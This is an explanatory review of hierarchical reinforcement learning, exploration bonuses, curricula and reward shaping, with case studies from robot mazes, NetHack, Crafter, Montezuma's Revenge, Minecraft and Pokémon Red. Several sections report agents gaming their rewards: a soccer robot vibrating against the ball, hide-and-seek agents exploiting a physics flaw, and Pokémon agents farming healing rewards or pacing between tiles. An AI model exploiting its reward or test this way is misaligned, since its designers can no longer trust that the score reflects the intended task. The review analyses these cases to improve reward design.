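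Exploration can be a worse problem than noise, because more computation averages out noise at a predictable rate but does little for an agent that never reaches a reward. If a robot has to make ten correct turns in a row, with four choices each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts. With twenty turns, it succeeds about once in a trillion.

Random actions also tend to cancel out. A robot that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away. Even a very crude hierarchy can provide this persistence.

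Frequent rewards don't always help. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, imagine a learner in New York that earns reward for getting closer to Paris. If it always moves in whatever direction reduces the distance, it will end up stuck in the easternmost corner of a room. To reach the airport, it may well need to take a subway that first goes away from Paris.

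### The options framework

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out a widely used formal account of hierarchy in 1999. They defined an option as a behaviour that can last for many steps. It has three parts:

- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, which contains the situations in which the agent may start the option
- a policy $\pi$, which chooses basic actions while the option is running
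- a termination function $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum in a three-room house. Cleaning a room is an option. The robot can start the option at the entrance to the room, the option's policy steers the robot around the floor, and the option ends at the door to the next room.

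In the simplest arrangement, a high-level policy picks an option based on the situation. The option's policy then acts until the termination function ends the option, and the high-level policy picks again. At the high level, an option is a single action that takes a variable amount of time, so the problem is a semi-Markov decision process. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that the standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees when they choose among options instead of basic actions.

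For an option that runs for τ steps, the one-step error used in estimating advantages becomes

$$\delta_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{\tau} V(s_{t+\tau}) - V(s_t)$$

The sum is the reward collected while the option runs, and setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary formula. If each room takes 400 steps, the vacuum's 1,200 basic actions become three high-level decisions. A learner that passes value back one decision at a time then needs three updates instead of 1,200 to carry value from the end of the job to the start.

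Hierarchy shortens the chain of predictions between a reward and the decision that led to it. It doesn't make a distant reward count for more, because the discount factor still applies to every basic step. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,200 steps away keeps about 30% of its value whether or not the agent uses options.

Designers can write each option's policy by hand, define a reward for each option and let the agent learn to earn it, or leave the agent to learn its options from the task's own reward. Johnson and Weitzenfeld describe two ways in which options learned from the task's reward degenerate. They may shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option may grow until it covers the whole task, and in either case the agent effectively has no hierarchy.

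### What a hierarchy gains and loses

When the agent can observe the full state, there is always an optimal policy that chooses a basic action at every step. Hierarchy is therefore never needed to express good behaviour in such problems, and can be justified only if it helps agents learn in practice.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, describe the trade-off with a result that Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric published in 2017. It concerns regret, the total reward that a learner misses during training compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start:

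$$\text{Regret}(M, T) = \text{Regret}(M_\Omega, m) + T\,(V^*_M - V^*_{M_\Omega})$$

$M$ is the original problem and $T$ is the number of basic steps. $M_\Omega$ is the problem of choosing among a fixed set of options, and $m$ is the number of choices made. Here, the two values $V^*$ are the highest reward per step that an agent can achieve in each problem.

The regret in $M_\Omega$ is the reward lost while learning when to use each option. This is typically less than the reward lost while learning the original task, because $m$ is much smaller than $T$. The rest of the formula is the reward lost because the options can't express the best behaviour, and it grows with every step.

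Suppose the best possible reward is 1 per step with basic actions but only 0.95 with the available options. A flat learner loses 20,000 points of reward before it masters the task. A hierarchical learner loses only 2,000 while it learns to use its options, but then loses 0.05 at every step. With these invented numbers, hierarchy gives more total reward only in training runs shorter than about 360,000 steps. This calculation assumes fixed options. An agent that keeps improving its options loses more reward while learning them, but it can reduce the permanent loss per step.

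Klissarov, Precup and colleagues argue for hierarchy. They compare a flat agent to a programmer who works in assembly language. Assembly might be the best choice for someone with unlimited time and a single program to write, but most large software would be impossible without reusable parts. In their view, hierarchical agents can explore by committing to a behaviour for a while, assign credit to a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and reuse skills in new tasks. An agent with a model of the world can also plan further ahead with options, because it needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time and so accumulates less error.

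The same overview also describes drawbacks of hierarchy. A robot with a fixed skill for opening doors may be unable to cope when a door sticks. Discovering a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, so it may only be worthwhile if the agent reuses what it has learned. Most experimental comparisons train and test an agent on one task, so they don't measure reuse, which advocates consider one of hierarchy's main benefits.

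### Simulated robots: easier learning or better data?

A hierarchical agent could do better because its high-level decisions are easier to learn, or because it collects more useful experience. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, designed experiments to separate these explanations.

The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical method, HIRO, a high-level policy chose a target position every ten steps, and a low-level policy earned reward for getting close to it. HIRO did well on these tasks within 10 million steps, while ordinary agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. This gap initially suggested that the tasks needed hierarchy.

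Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It chose the forces on the robot's joints directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that it learned from the sum of rewards over several steps, with three steps working best. If high-level decisions made learning easier, it should have struggled even with the hierarchical agent's data. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards without that data still failed, so the data was what they lacked.

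The team also gave flat agents two new ways of exploring:

- In Explore & Exploit, one policy learned the task and another learned to walk to random positions. Every so often, a random draw decided which of them would control the robot next.
- In Switching Ensemble, five policies all learned the task, and a randomly chosen one took control for several steps at a time.

Neither method has a controller that learns to choose goals. Explore & Exploit still matched the hierarchical agent on every task except the one that combined a maze with a block, and Switching Ensemble matched it on all but one of the block-pushing tasks. Both usually did much better when a policy kept control for several steps than when control could change at every step. The team concluded that the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came mostly from exploration.

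This is good evidence that hierarchy was not necessary here, but the successful alternatives were not plain reinforcement learning either. Like hierarchical methods, they stuck with a choice for several steps at a time. Explore & Exploit also borrowed the use of map positions as goals, which people had chosen as a useful way to describe what the robot should aim for. Both alternatives worked better with a separate network for each policy. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of tasks and hierarchical designs and didn't test transfer.

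### NetHack: the strongest evidence for hierarchy

Scale is an obvious objection to experiments like these. OpenAI Five showed what a flat method could do with vast amounts of experience, while researchers typically trained hierarchical agents on only a few million steps. One reason was that fast training systems process many games at once, which is harder in a hierarchical system because the games may be running different options with different rewards.

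Henaff and colleagues, most of them at Meta, solved this with Scalable Option Learning (SOL). A single network represents the controller and all the options, with an extra input indicating which is active. SOL processed 43,000 steps of NetHack a second, compared with 50,000 for a flat version of PPO and between 55 and 1,200 for four earlier hierarchical methods. A standard policy gradient trains every part of SOL, so the hierarchy adds to a generic learning rule rather than replacing it.

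In NetHack, the player descends through randomly generated dungeon levels to recover an amulet, and a successful game often lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Henaff and colleagues gave SOL two options, one rewarded when the game score rose and the other when the character's health rose. The controller was rewarded only for the score, and it chose which option to run and for how long.

The team compared SOL with two flat PPO agents and another hierarchical agent. One flat agent received only the task reward. The other received a weighted sum of the task reward and the option rewards, with weights chosen by a grid search. The rival hierarchical agent had to learn its options from the task reward alone. The researchers also designed three small tasks in which a learner could easily get stuck:

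| Task | Difficulty | The other three agents | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting zombies | Retreating to heal takes dozens of steps and earns nothing | Stalled at about 5 kills | Far more kills, and still improving |
| Collecting gold | Taking the stairs earns a large reward but ends the game | 20 to 23 points | Close to the maximum of 28 |
| G-shaped maze | The route first leads away from the goal | No successes | About 70% success |
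| Full NetHack, 30 billion steps | Very long games with many skills to learn | Similar scores | A higher score, and still rising |

Neither the hierarchy nor the extra rewards helped much alone, but the combination did. The flat agents still did poorly on the zombie and gold tasks after more training. However, flat PPO solved all the benchmark's standard mazes when it trained for long enough, so the team had to design a harder maze to show an advantage. Success on an older "long-horizon" benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about whether hierarchy is needed at this scale.

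The flat agent with the extra rewards is the most important comparison, because it had the same hand-written information as SOL, though in a less convenient form. A constant reward for gaining health, with a matching penalty for losing it, discourages an agent from fighting at all. SOL's controller could instead switch to the health option when the character was badly hurt. The experiment shows that SOL used these rewards better than a flat agent that received their fixed sum, but not that SOL would beat a flat agent whose extra rewards changed with the situation.

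SOL can also work without hand-written option rewards, at least on small problems. In one variant, a classifier predicted from the game state which option was running, and options earned reward for being easy to recognise. This agent learned more slowly than the original on the zombie and gold tasks but reached a similar level. On the full game, SOL's options used rewards that people chose or, in another version, that a language model helped create.

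The NetHack result calls for caution for two further reasons. An agent can increase its score by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters, so a higher score does not necessarily mean progress through the dungeon. The flat agents may also have discounted future rewards too heavily. Matthews and colleagues, a team that includes Henaff, kept most of SOL's settings but raised the discount factor to 0.999, and found that flat PPO kept improving as the discount factor rose to 0.9995.

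### Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces

Matthews and colleagues replaced the score with a "scout" reward for revealing new parts of the map, which an agent can't keep collecting without going deeper. They added four other rewards, for returning to an earlier level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience points. Their method, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), lets the controller choose a weight for each reward, whereas SOL's controller would have to pick one reward at a time. The low-level policy then tries to maximise the weighted sum for up to 128 steps. Each of the five weights has three settings, which gives 243 combinations.

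HBS learned more slowly than SOL and flat PPO at first, overtook them at about 5 billion steps, and finished ahead after 40 billion. It regularly reached landmarks in both of the dungeon's early branches, whereas flat PPO trained only on the scout reward tended to keep descending and never go back. In the regret example, by contrast, hierarchy helped early in training and hurt later. A plausible reason for HBS's slow start and later lead is that it had to learn a whole family of low-level behaviours from scratch, but could then express more with them. The result supports the claim that hierarchy can improve final performance, but not the more common claim that it needs less experience.

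The flat baseline was tuned reasonably but not exhaustively. PPO received the same extra rewards, and the team tried several weights for each of them separately, as well as all of them together. They did not try every combination, which would have meant 81 settings with five runs each, and a typical run took more than 10 billion steps to converge. An untested fixed combination might have narrowed the gap. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the best flat setting included the reward for eating.

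The team then tested whether HBS did better because its controller could look further ahead. Varying the controller's discount factor in runs of 8 billion steps made little difference. Even with a discount factor close to 0.99 (a half-life of about 69 steps), HBS beat flat PPO at its best setting of 0.9995 (about 1,386 steps). HBS also improved as the team gave it more rewards to combine, while SOL got worse. Matthews and colleagues suggest that HBS automatically adjusts extra rewards during a game, and conclude that its benefits come from exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

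That agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found on much smaller tasks, but the evidence is less direct. The low-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout and learned as if its current weights would apply for the rest of the game, so it could have been optimising for rewards several hundred steps ahead even when the controller wasn't. A more decisive test would be to train a flat shadow agent on the experience that HBS collects, as Nachum and colleagues did with their robots. If the shadow agent caught up, better data would explain the advantage of HBS.

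In NetHack, flat PPO's performance collapsed at discount factors above 0.9995, probably because the return estimates became too noisy. OpenAI Five learned with a half-life of 2,310 steps and benefited from even longer horizons. The difference may arise because each of its updates could use about 90 times as many time steps as the NetHack agents' updates, which would average out much more noise. If so, the collapse reflects the scale of the NetHack experiments rather than a fixed limit on flat agents. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the two games differ in many other ways.

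NetHack's interface also helps somewhat with long horizons. An agent can type a number before a command to repeat it, so it can wait and heal for 99 turns with a few key presses, and the trained agents learned to do this. A flat agent with such commands has a few ready-made options.

### Building time structure into the network

An agent can have a hierarchy without a controller that hands out goals. DeepMind built a single agent that operates on two timescales to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) report in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that a pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players.

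The agent had two recurrent networks. The fast one updated at every step, 15 times a second, and the slow one updated once every 5 to 20 steps. At each update, the slow network predicted a set of internal variables for the steps until its next update, but it did not choose goals or skills. The fast network adjusted those variables using new observations, and the agent chose its actions from them. Training penalised the fast network for departing from the slow network's prediction, which encouraged the agent to keep behaving in a similar way unless it had a good reason to change.

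DeepMind measured the effect of this design in a version of the game without opponents, where two copies of an agent fetched flags in mazes they had never seen. The full agent scored 37 flags per match, and a version without the two timescales scored 23. When both versions trained specifically for this task, they scored 44 and 30. The full agent also learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, which the researchers saw only in agents with two timescales.

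The 14-flag difference probably exaggerates the effect of the timescales. The full agent also had a separate memory module, which the simpler version appears to have lacked, since it used a single ordinary LSTM. The reward also mattered. Agents without the two timescales scored 14 flags when they learned from the game's standard points, compared with 23 when an evolutionary process adjusted the reward for each event.

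Those adjusted rewards may have provided much of the link between actions and the final result. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 at 15 steps a second, so the weight given to a future reward halved with every 4.6 seconds of delay, in a game lasting five minutes. The slow network's timescale was even shorter, at 1.3 seconds or less. The two-timescale design seems to have helped more with memory and consistent movement than with planning a whole match.

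### Crafter: how much hierarchy does a flat network learn?

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, with 22 achievements that depend on one another. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the agent has to collect wood, build a table and stand near it. The agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game, and every game takes place in a new world. Many researchers had approached such problems with hierarchical agents or agents that learn a model of the world, because they believed an explicit component for long-term planning would help.

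Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, first tried to improve plain PPO. They enlarged the network, normalised the signals between its layers and rescaled the targets for the value function. None of these changes was specific to Crafter, and together they raised PPO's score from 8.17 to 15.60 in a million steps of training. The score is a geometric mean of the success rates for all 22 achievements, which gives extra weight to rare ones. DreamerV3, which learns a world model and held the previous record for agents trained from scratch, scored 14.77 with about 50 times as many parameters, though it unlocked slightly more achievements per game on average (10.92 against 10.32).

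Much of the gap between the original PPO and planning methods came from ordinary implementation choices, so comparing the two would have made planning look essential. The hierarchical method SEA scored only 1.22, but this isn't a fair measure of hierarchy because SEA originally relied on 200 million steps of recorded data to work out how the achievements depend on one another.

Moon and colleagues also looked for signs that the flat network had learned this structure. They froze the trained network and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal representation of a moment in the game, which achievement the player would unlock next. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing evenly among the 22 achievements, although always guessing a common achievement could do better than 4.5%. Some of the accuracy may also come from the player's inventory,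 which is visible on the screen and helps show which achievements are possible next. As with the Dota decoders, being able to predict the next event from the network's representation doesn't show that the network has a plan to bring it about.

The researchers then added a method called achievement distillation. After every few rounds of PPO, an extra training phase makes the network's representation of each moment more similar to that of the next achievement in the same game. This phase also matches up the same achievement across different games. The policy receives the most recent achievement as an extra input. The method is specialised in that it relies on each reward marking a completed subtask, but it has no high-level controller.

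With this addition, the classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6% and the Crafter score rose to 21.79, still far below the human expert score of about 50. Predicting the next achievement accounted for more than half of the improvement in score. The experiment suggests that a flat network can learn part of a task's hierarchy from reward alone, and that an agent given only a million steps of experience learns faster when its training objective directs it towards the rest of the hierarchy.

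## Rare rewards: shaping, curricula and exploration

Hierarchy helped the simulated robots mostly by improving their exploration, and in NetHack it worked only in combination with extra rewards. Exploration matters most when an agent almost never earns a reward. People can then add rewards for intermediate progress, start the agent closer to the goal, give it opponents, or reward it for reaching unfamiliar situations. These methods all leave PPO's update rule largely unchanged, but they differ in how much they rely on someone who already knows how to do the task.

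### Why a policy gradient stalls

The robot in the earlier example has to make ten correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, and succeeds by chance about once in a million attempts. If it earns 1 point for succeeding and nothing otherwise, and PPO trains on batches of 1,000 attempts, about one batch in a thousand contains a success. In the other batches, every return is zero. Once the value function also predicts zero, every advantage is zero and so is the policy gradient, so a larger network or more passes over the same data won't help.

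Because of PPO's clipping, a single update after a lucky success raises the probability of each correct move only from 25% to roughly 30%. That makes the whole ten-move sequence about six times as likely ($1.2^{10}$), but the next success is still some 170,000 attempts away.

If the agent earned a reward for each correct move, it would need about four tries to find each one, or about 40 in total if it learned each move from a single success. But someone would have to know the correct moves in advance to set up those rewards.

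Self-play avoids the problem of rare rewards because one side wins every finished game. Even the Dota agents that OpenAI rewarded only for winning always had wins to learn from.

### Shaping that keeps the goal intact

Extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot stands one step from a goal that is worth 3 points and ends the attempt, and its designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing earns 4. Stepping back and forth forever earns 0.9 + 0.73 + 0.59 and so on, or about 4.7, so a well-trained robot will never finish.

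Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which expresses how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

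because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. If the attempt ends in a situation with zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. If it never ends, the last term shrinks to nothing as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the agent's choices don't affect the total, so they can't affect which policy is best.

Let the robot's potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. Finishing from one step away earns 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 in extra reward. Stepping back earns −0.8 and stepping forward again earns 1.1, so a full lap is worth 0.19 after discounting, and pacing forever also adds up to exactly 1. Finishing is therefore better, because it also earns the goal's 3 points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn some shaping reward, but looping can't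 earn more of it in total than any other behaviour.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any way of adding rewards for transitions other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward can make a bad policy optimal. When attempts have finite length, the potential must be zero wherever an attempt can end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) satisfies this condition and uses a vision-language model to supply the potentials.

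The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may still fail to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful places. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why. In Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every action in every situation, shaping has exactly the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. A good guess can save a huge amount of exploration, and experience eventually corrects a bad one if the agent explores enough.

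Most shaping in practice, including the rewards for gold and towers in Dota, doesn't take this form and has no such guarantee. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball to collect the bonus repeatedly and never tries to score.

### Opponents as a curriculum

Opponents can provide a series of increasingly difficult tasks without anyone designing them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) tested this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, every hider earned 1 point if all the hiders were out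 of sight and lost 1 point if any was visible. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned or lost points. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

The agents trained by self-play with PPO, on the same Rapid system as OpenAI Five. Each new strategy gave the other team a reason to find an answer:

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
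|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

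The team had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, but agents later learned box surfing, which relied on a flaw in the simulator that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. An agent can exploit mistakes in the simulated physics as well as in the reward.

The results depended heavily on two parts of the set-up. Even with one agent per side, all six strategies appeared when the walls, box shapes and starting positions were random. Only two appeared when there were no walls and everything else was fixed. The value function also received information about the whole arena during training, including what the agents themselves couldn't see. When the team removed this information, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of compute. The learning rule was standard, but training relied on information available only because the game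 was a simulation.

Baker and colleagues compared training on hide-and-seek with training on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. When the bonus counted only the positions of the boxes, agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it counted everything the agents could observe, box movement fell sharply, presumably because almost any small change was now new. Someone therefore had to choose what the bonus counted, whereas competition made that choice unnecessary in hide-and-seek. But movement is only a rough measure of useful behaviour. On five test tasks, agents pretrained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than the alternatives on three. They had no advantage at counting hidden objects or at building a shelter around a target, so their long practice at building shelters apparently hadn't given them a skill they could easily reuse.

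Competition also gives designers little control over what agents learn. In another version, hiders had to protect food, and the team hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner before play began and wall them in.

### Montezuma's Revenge

A task without opponents needs another source of progress. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player searches underground rooms for keys and treasure. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up to a key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps (Salimans and Chen, 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*).

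Hierarchical agents made some of the early progress. In 2016 Tejas Kulkarni, Karthik Narasimhan and colleagues built a two-level agent that learned to fetch the first key. Its upper level chose an object for the lower level to reach, and a hand-made detector found the objects. DeepMind's FeUdal Networks (2017) learned its own goals and scored up to 2,600, while a non-hierarchical agent with a similar memory scored about 400. These results made it reasonable to think that the game needed a hierarchical agent.

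Plain PPO's results are consistent with this. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that PPO averaged 29 points after 500 million steps, and quotes a score of 1,797 from another team's runs. Both scores are poor, and the difference between them suggests that the result depends a lot on whether an agent happens to find the first few rewards.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a bonus for novelty. Their method uses two neural networks that take the screen as input. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to predict the first's output on screens the agent has seen. The prediction is usually worse on new screens than on familiar ones, so the prediction error serves as the agent's bonus. Rewarding errors in predicting the next screen instead can trap an agent in front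 of anything random, such as a television showing static. The first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so static on its own doesn't make that output impossible to predict.

Burda and colleagues made one change to PPO, training separate value estimates for points and novelty and adding them together. This let the novelty bonus keep counting after the character died, so that the agent wouldn't avoid risky jumps, while points stopped counting at the end of the game, so that the agent couldn't keep collecting an easy early reward, dying and starting over. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished it. They believed it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Agents trained on the novelty bonus alone still found more than half the rooms. Novelty is an unusually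 good guide in this game because reaching new rooms means finding keys to open doors.

Salimans and Chen used PPO without a novelty bonus and instead changed where attempts started. They recorded one 15-minute game that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began just before the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, they moved the start back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning. In the ten-move example, the agent would first learn the tenth move, then the ninth and tenth, and so on. At four tries per stage, it needs at most 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 moves. The total grows with the square of the sequence's length rather than exponentially.

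The agent scored 74,500 after about 50 billion frames. It found extra diamonds and used a key that its trainers hadn't known would reappear after a while. But it depended on nearly exact repetition. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the agent's actions, the average score fell to about 10,000. The same method worked much less well on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues published in 2019, removed the need for a recorded human demonstration. The program saved the game at every sufficiently different screen it reached, returned to promising saves and explored from them with random actions. The best action sequences then replaced the demonstration in Salimans and Chen's method, which trained a policy that could cope with randomly repeated actions.

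| Method | Score | What people supplied | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | Up to 2,600 | Nothing specific to the game | Specialised (hierarchy) |
| Plain PPO | 29 or 1,797 | Nothing specific to the game | Generic |
| PPO with a contingency-aware bonus | 11,618 | Nothing specific to the game | Mixture |
| PPO from one demonstration | 74,500, or about 10,000 with repeated actions | A recorded game and the ability to restart from any point in it | Generic rule, specialised curriculum |
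| Go-Explore | Over 43,000 | The ability to save and restore the game | Specialised exploration, then PPO |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Over 650,000 | The same, plus features such as room numbers and keys | Specialised exploration, then PPO |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because different teams added different amounts of randomness. Even so, plain PPO wasn't enough. Agents needed a reliable way to reach new parts of the game, but they didn't need hierarchy. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 used novelty bonuses to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari collection, so by that measure Montezuma's Revenge is no longer an open problem.

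### Diamonds in Minecraft

To mine a diamond in *Minecraft*, a player has to chop wood, craft a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for a third, and then dig deep underground. Each item depends on earlier ones, and every world is different.

In the MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021, researchers tried to train agents to find a diamond in Minecraft with 8 million steps of play and a large set of human recordings. No entry found a diamond in 2019. Hierarchical agents, which split the chain of items into subtasks, won in 2019 and 2020, and in the main research track in 2021. Because experience was limited, these results are better evidence about efficiency than about what an agent without this hierarchy could eventually learn.

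OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) used human gameplay videos to train a Minecraft agent. OpenAI first trained a network to infer key presses from video, using a small set of recordings in which the key presses were known. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which a second network learned to imitate. OpenAI improved the second network's policy using an algorithm closely related to PPO, with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent crafted the pickaxe, which requires three diamonds, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent trained from random weights with the same algorithm and rewards learned almost nothing. The method is a mixture that combines a generic learning rule with imitation of human videos, which replaced most of the exploration.

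DreamerV3, the world-model agent from the Crafter comparison, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. Danijar Hafner and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. It learns to predict how the game will develop and trains its policy largely on those predictions. All its runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, while the model-free baselines, including PPO, got no further than an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 is more complex than a plain policy gradient method, but its designers didn't build it for Minecraft, and the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks.

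The set-up did help the agent. It earned a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items leading to the diamond, and it could craft items with single actions. Blocks also broke faster than in the normal game, because an agent that samples its actions at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one at normal speed.

Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), returned to using human recordings. It trained only on existing footage and play simulated by its own world model, without interacting with the game, and found diamonds in under 1% of its test games. By 2025, agents could find diamonds with or without human examples, but no plain policy gradient trained from scratch had done so in these comparisons.

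### Pokémon Red

Work on the 1996 game *Pokémon Red* is closer to the Dota result, because researchers used ordinary PPO and put nearly all their effort into the reward and the interface. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-million-parameter network on roughly the first fifth of the game. Its inputs were a small greyscale version of the screen, a map of places it had already visited and a few facts from the game's memory, and it pressed one button at a time.

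The agent earned 2 points for each event in the story or important battle and 0.005 for each new place it visited. It also earned rewards for healing its Pokémon and for raising their levels. The team removed or changed these rewards one at a time:

| Agent | Beat Brock (first gym) | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty (second gym) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards, starting with Squirtle | 99% | 85% | 27% |
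| No reward for levels | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| No reward for healing | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| Ten times the reward for new places | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward for new places | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four rewards, starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur, no reward for healing | 97% | 26% | 0% |
| Skilled human players | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results varied widely between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences show how sensitive the agent was to its rewards. Without the exploration reward it barely left its home town, and with that reward set ten times higher it avoided battles to save steps for walking.

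The Bulbasaur agent found a way to collect the healing reward repeatedly. In a cave on the way to Cerulean City, it fought wild Zubats with a move that drains the opponent's health, while the Zubats drained its health in return. These nearly endless battles produced about 400 healing events per game, compared with 13 for the Squirtle agent, and the Bulbasaur agent never reached the city. The formula rewarded every gain in health but did not penalise losses, which is the same mistake as rewarding a robot for stepping forward without penalising it for stepping back.

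The shaped rewards didn't solve the problem of the long horizon either. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it always took Charmander, although Squirtle is better against Brock. Charmander was one or two steps closer, so the reward for picking it came slightly sooner. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.997 reduces a reward that distant to about 0.01% of its value. Pleines and colleagues suggest hierarchical training as a remedy but didn't test it.

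David Rubinstein, who worked on that paper, and several collaborators then attempted the whole game, and reported in February 2025 that a small trained policy could beat it. *RL Algorithm and Policy* describes the network, which had about 5 million parameters and an LSTM and was trained with PPO. Its inputs included a long list of the game's own records of which events had happened. According to *The Environment*, another page of the project, scripts gave the agent unlimited money, threw away surplus items, taught its Pokémon two moves needed to pass obstacles and solved the boulder puzzles. The team thought more tuning could make some of these scripts unnecessary. It had already removed the scripts for cutting down trees, the obstacle that no agent in the earlier paper got past.

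Shaping remains difficult to get right. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found that their first PPO agents paced between two tiles to collect a reward for movement, pressed the same button repeatedly, and in one case learned to save the game. With penalties for repetition, the share of games with obvious loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, since the penalties target much the same behaviour as the definition of a loop. Even then, the agents left the first house in about 65% of attempts and won the first battle in about half. They had trained for only a few hundred thousand steps on a single machine, so the results are stronger evidence that shaping is fragile than that PPO is limited.

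### Does shaping replace the special method?

In Minecraft, the hierarchical MineRL entries used the chain of items as a list of subtasks, while DreamerV3 received much the same chain as a list of rewards. In Pokémon Red, people similarly rewarded story events, and they scripted some of the steps that the agent hadn't learned from rewards. In these cases, shaping mostly moved the expert's knowledge from the algorithm into the rewards.

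Replacing a hierarchical controller with a list of rewards is still useful, because the list is much easier to write and an agent can find better ways of earning the rewards than its designers had in mind. But a subtask can specify when to pursue something, and this information is lost when the reward is fixed. In NetHack, the flat agent with a constant reward for health did worse than the hierarchical one that could decide when health mattered. The Zubat battles are a more extreme example of the same weakness.

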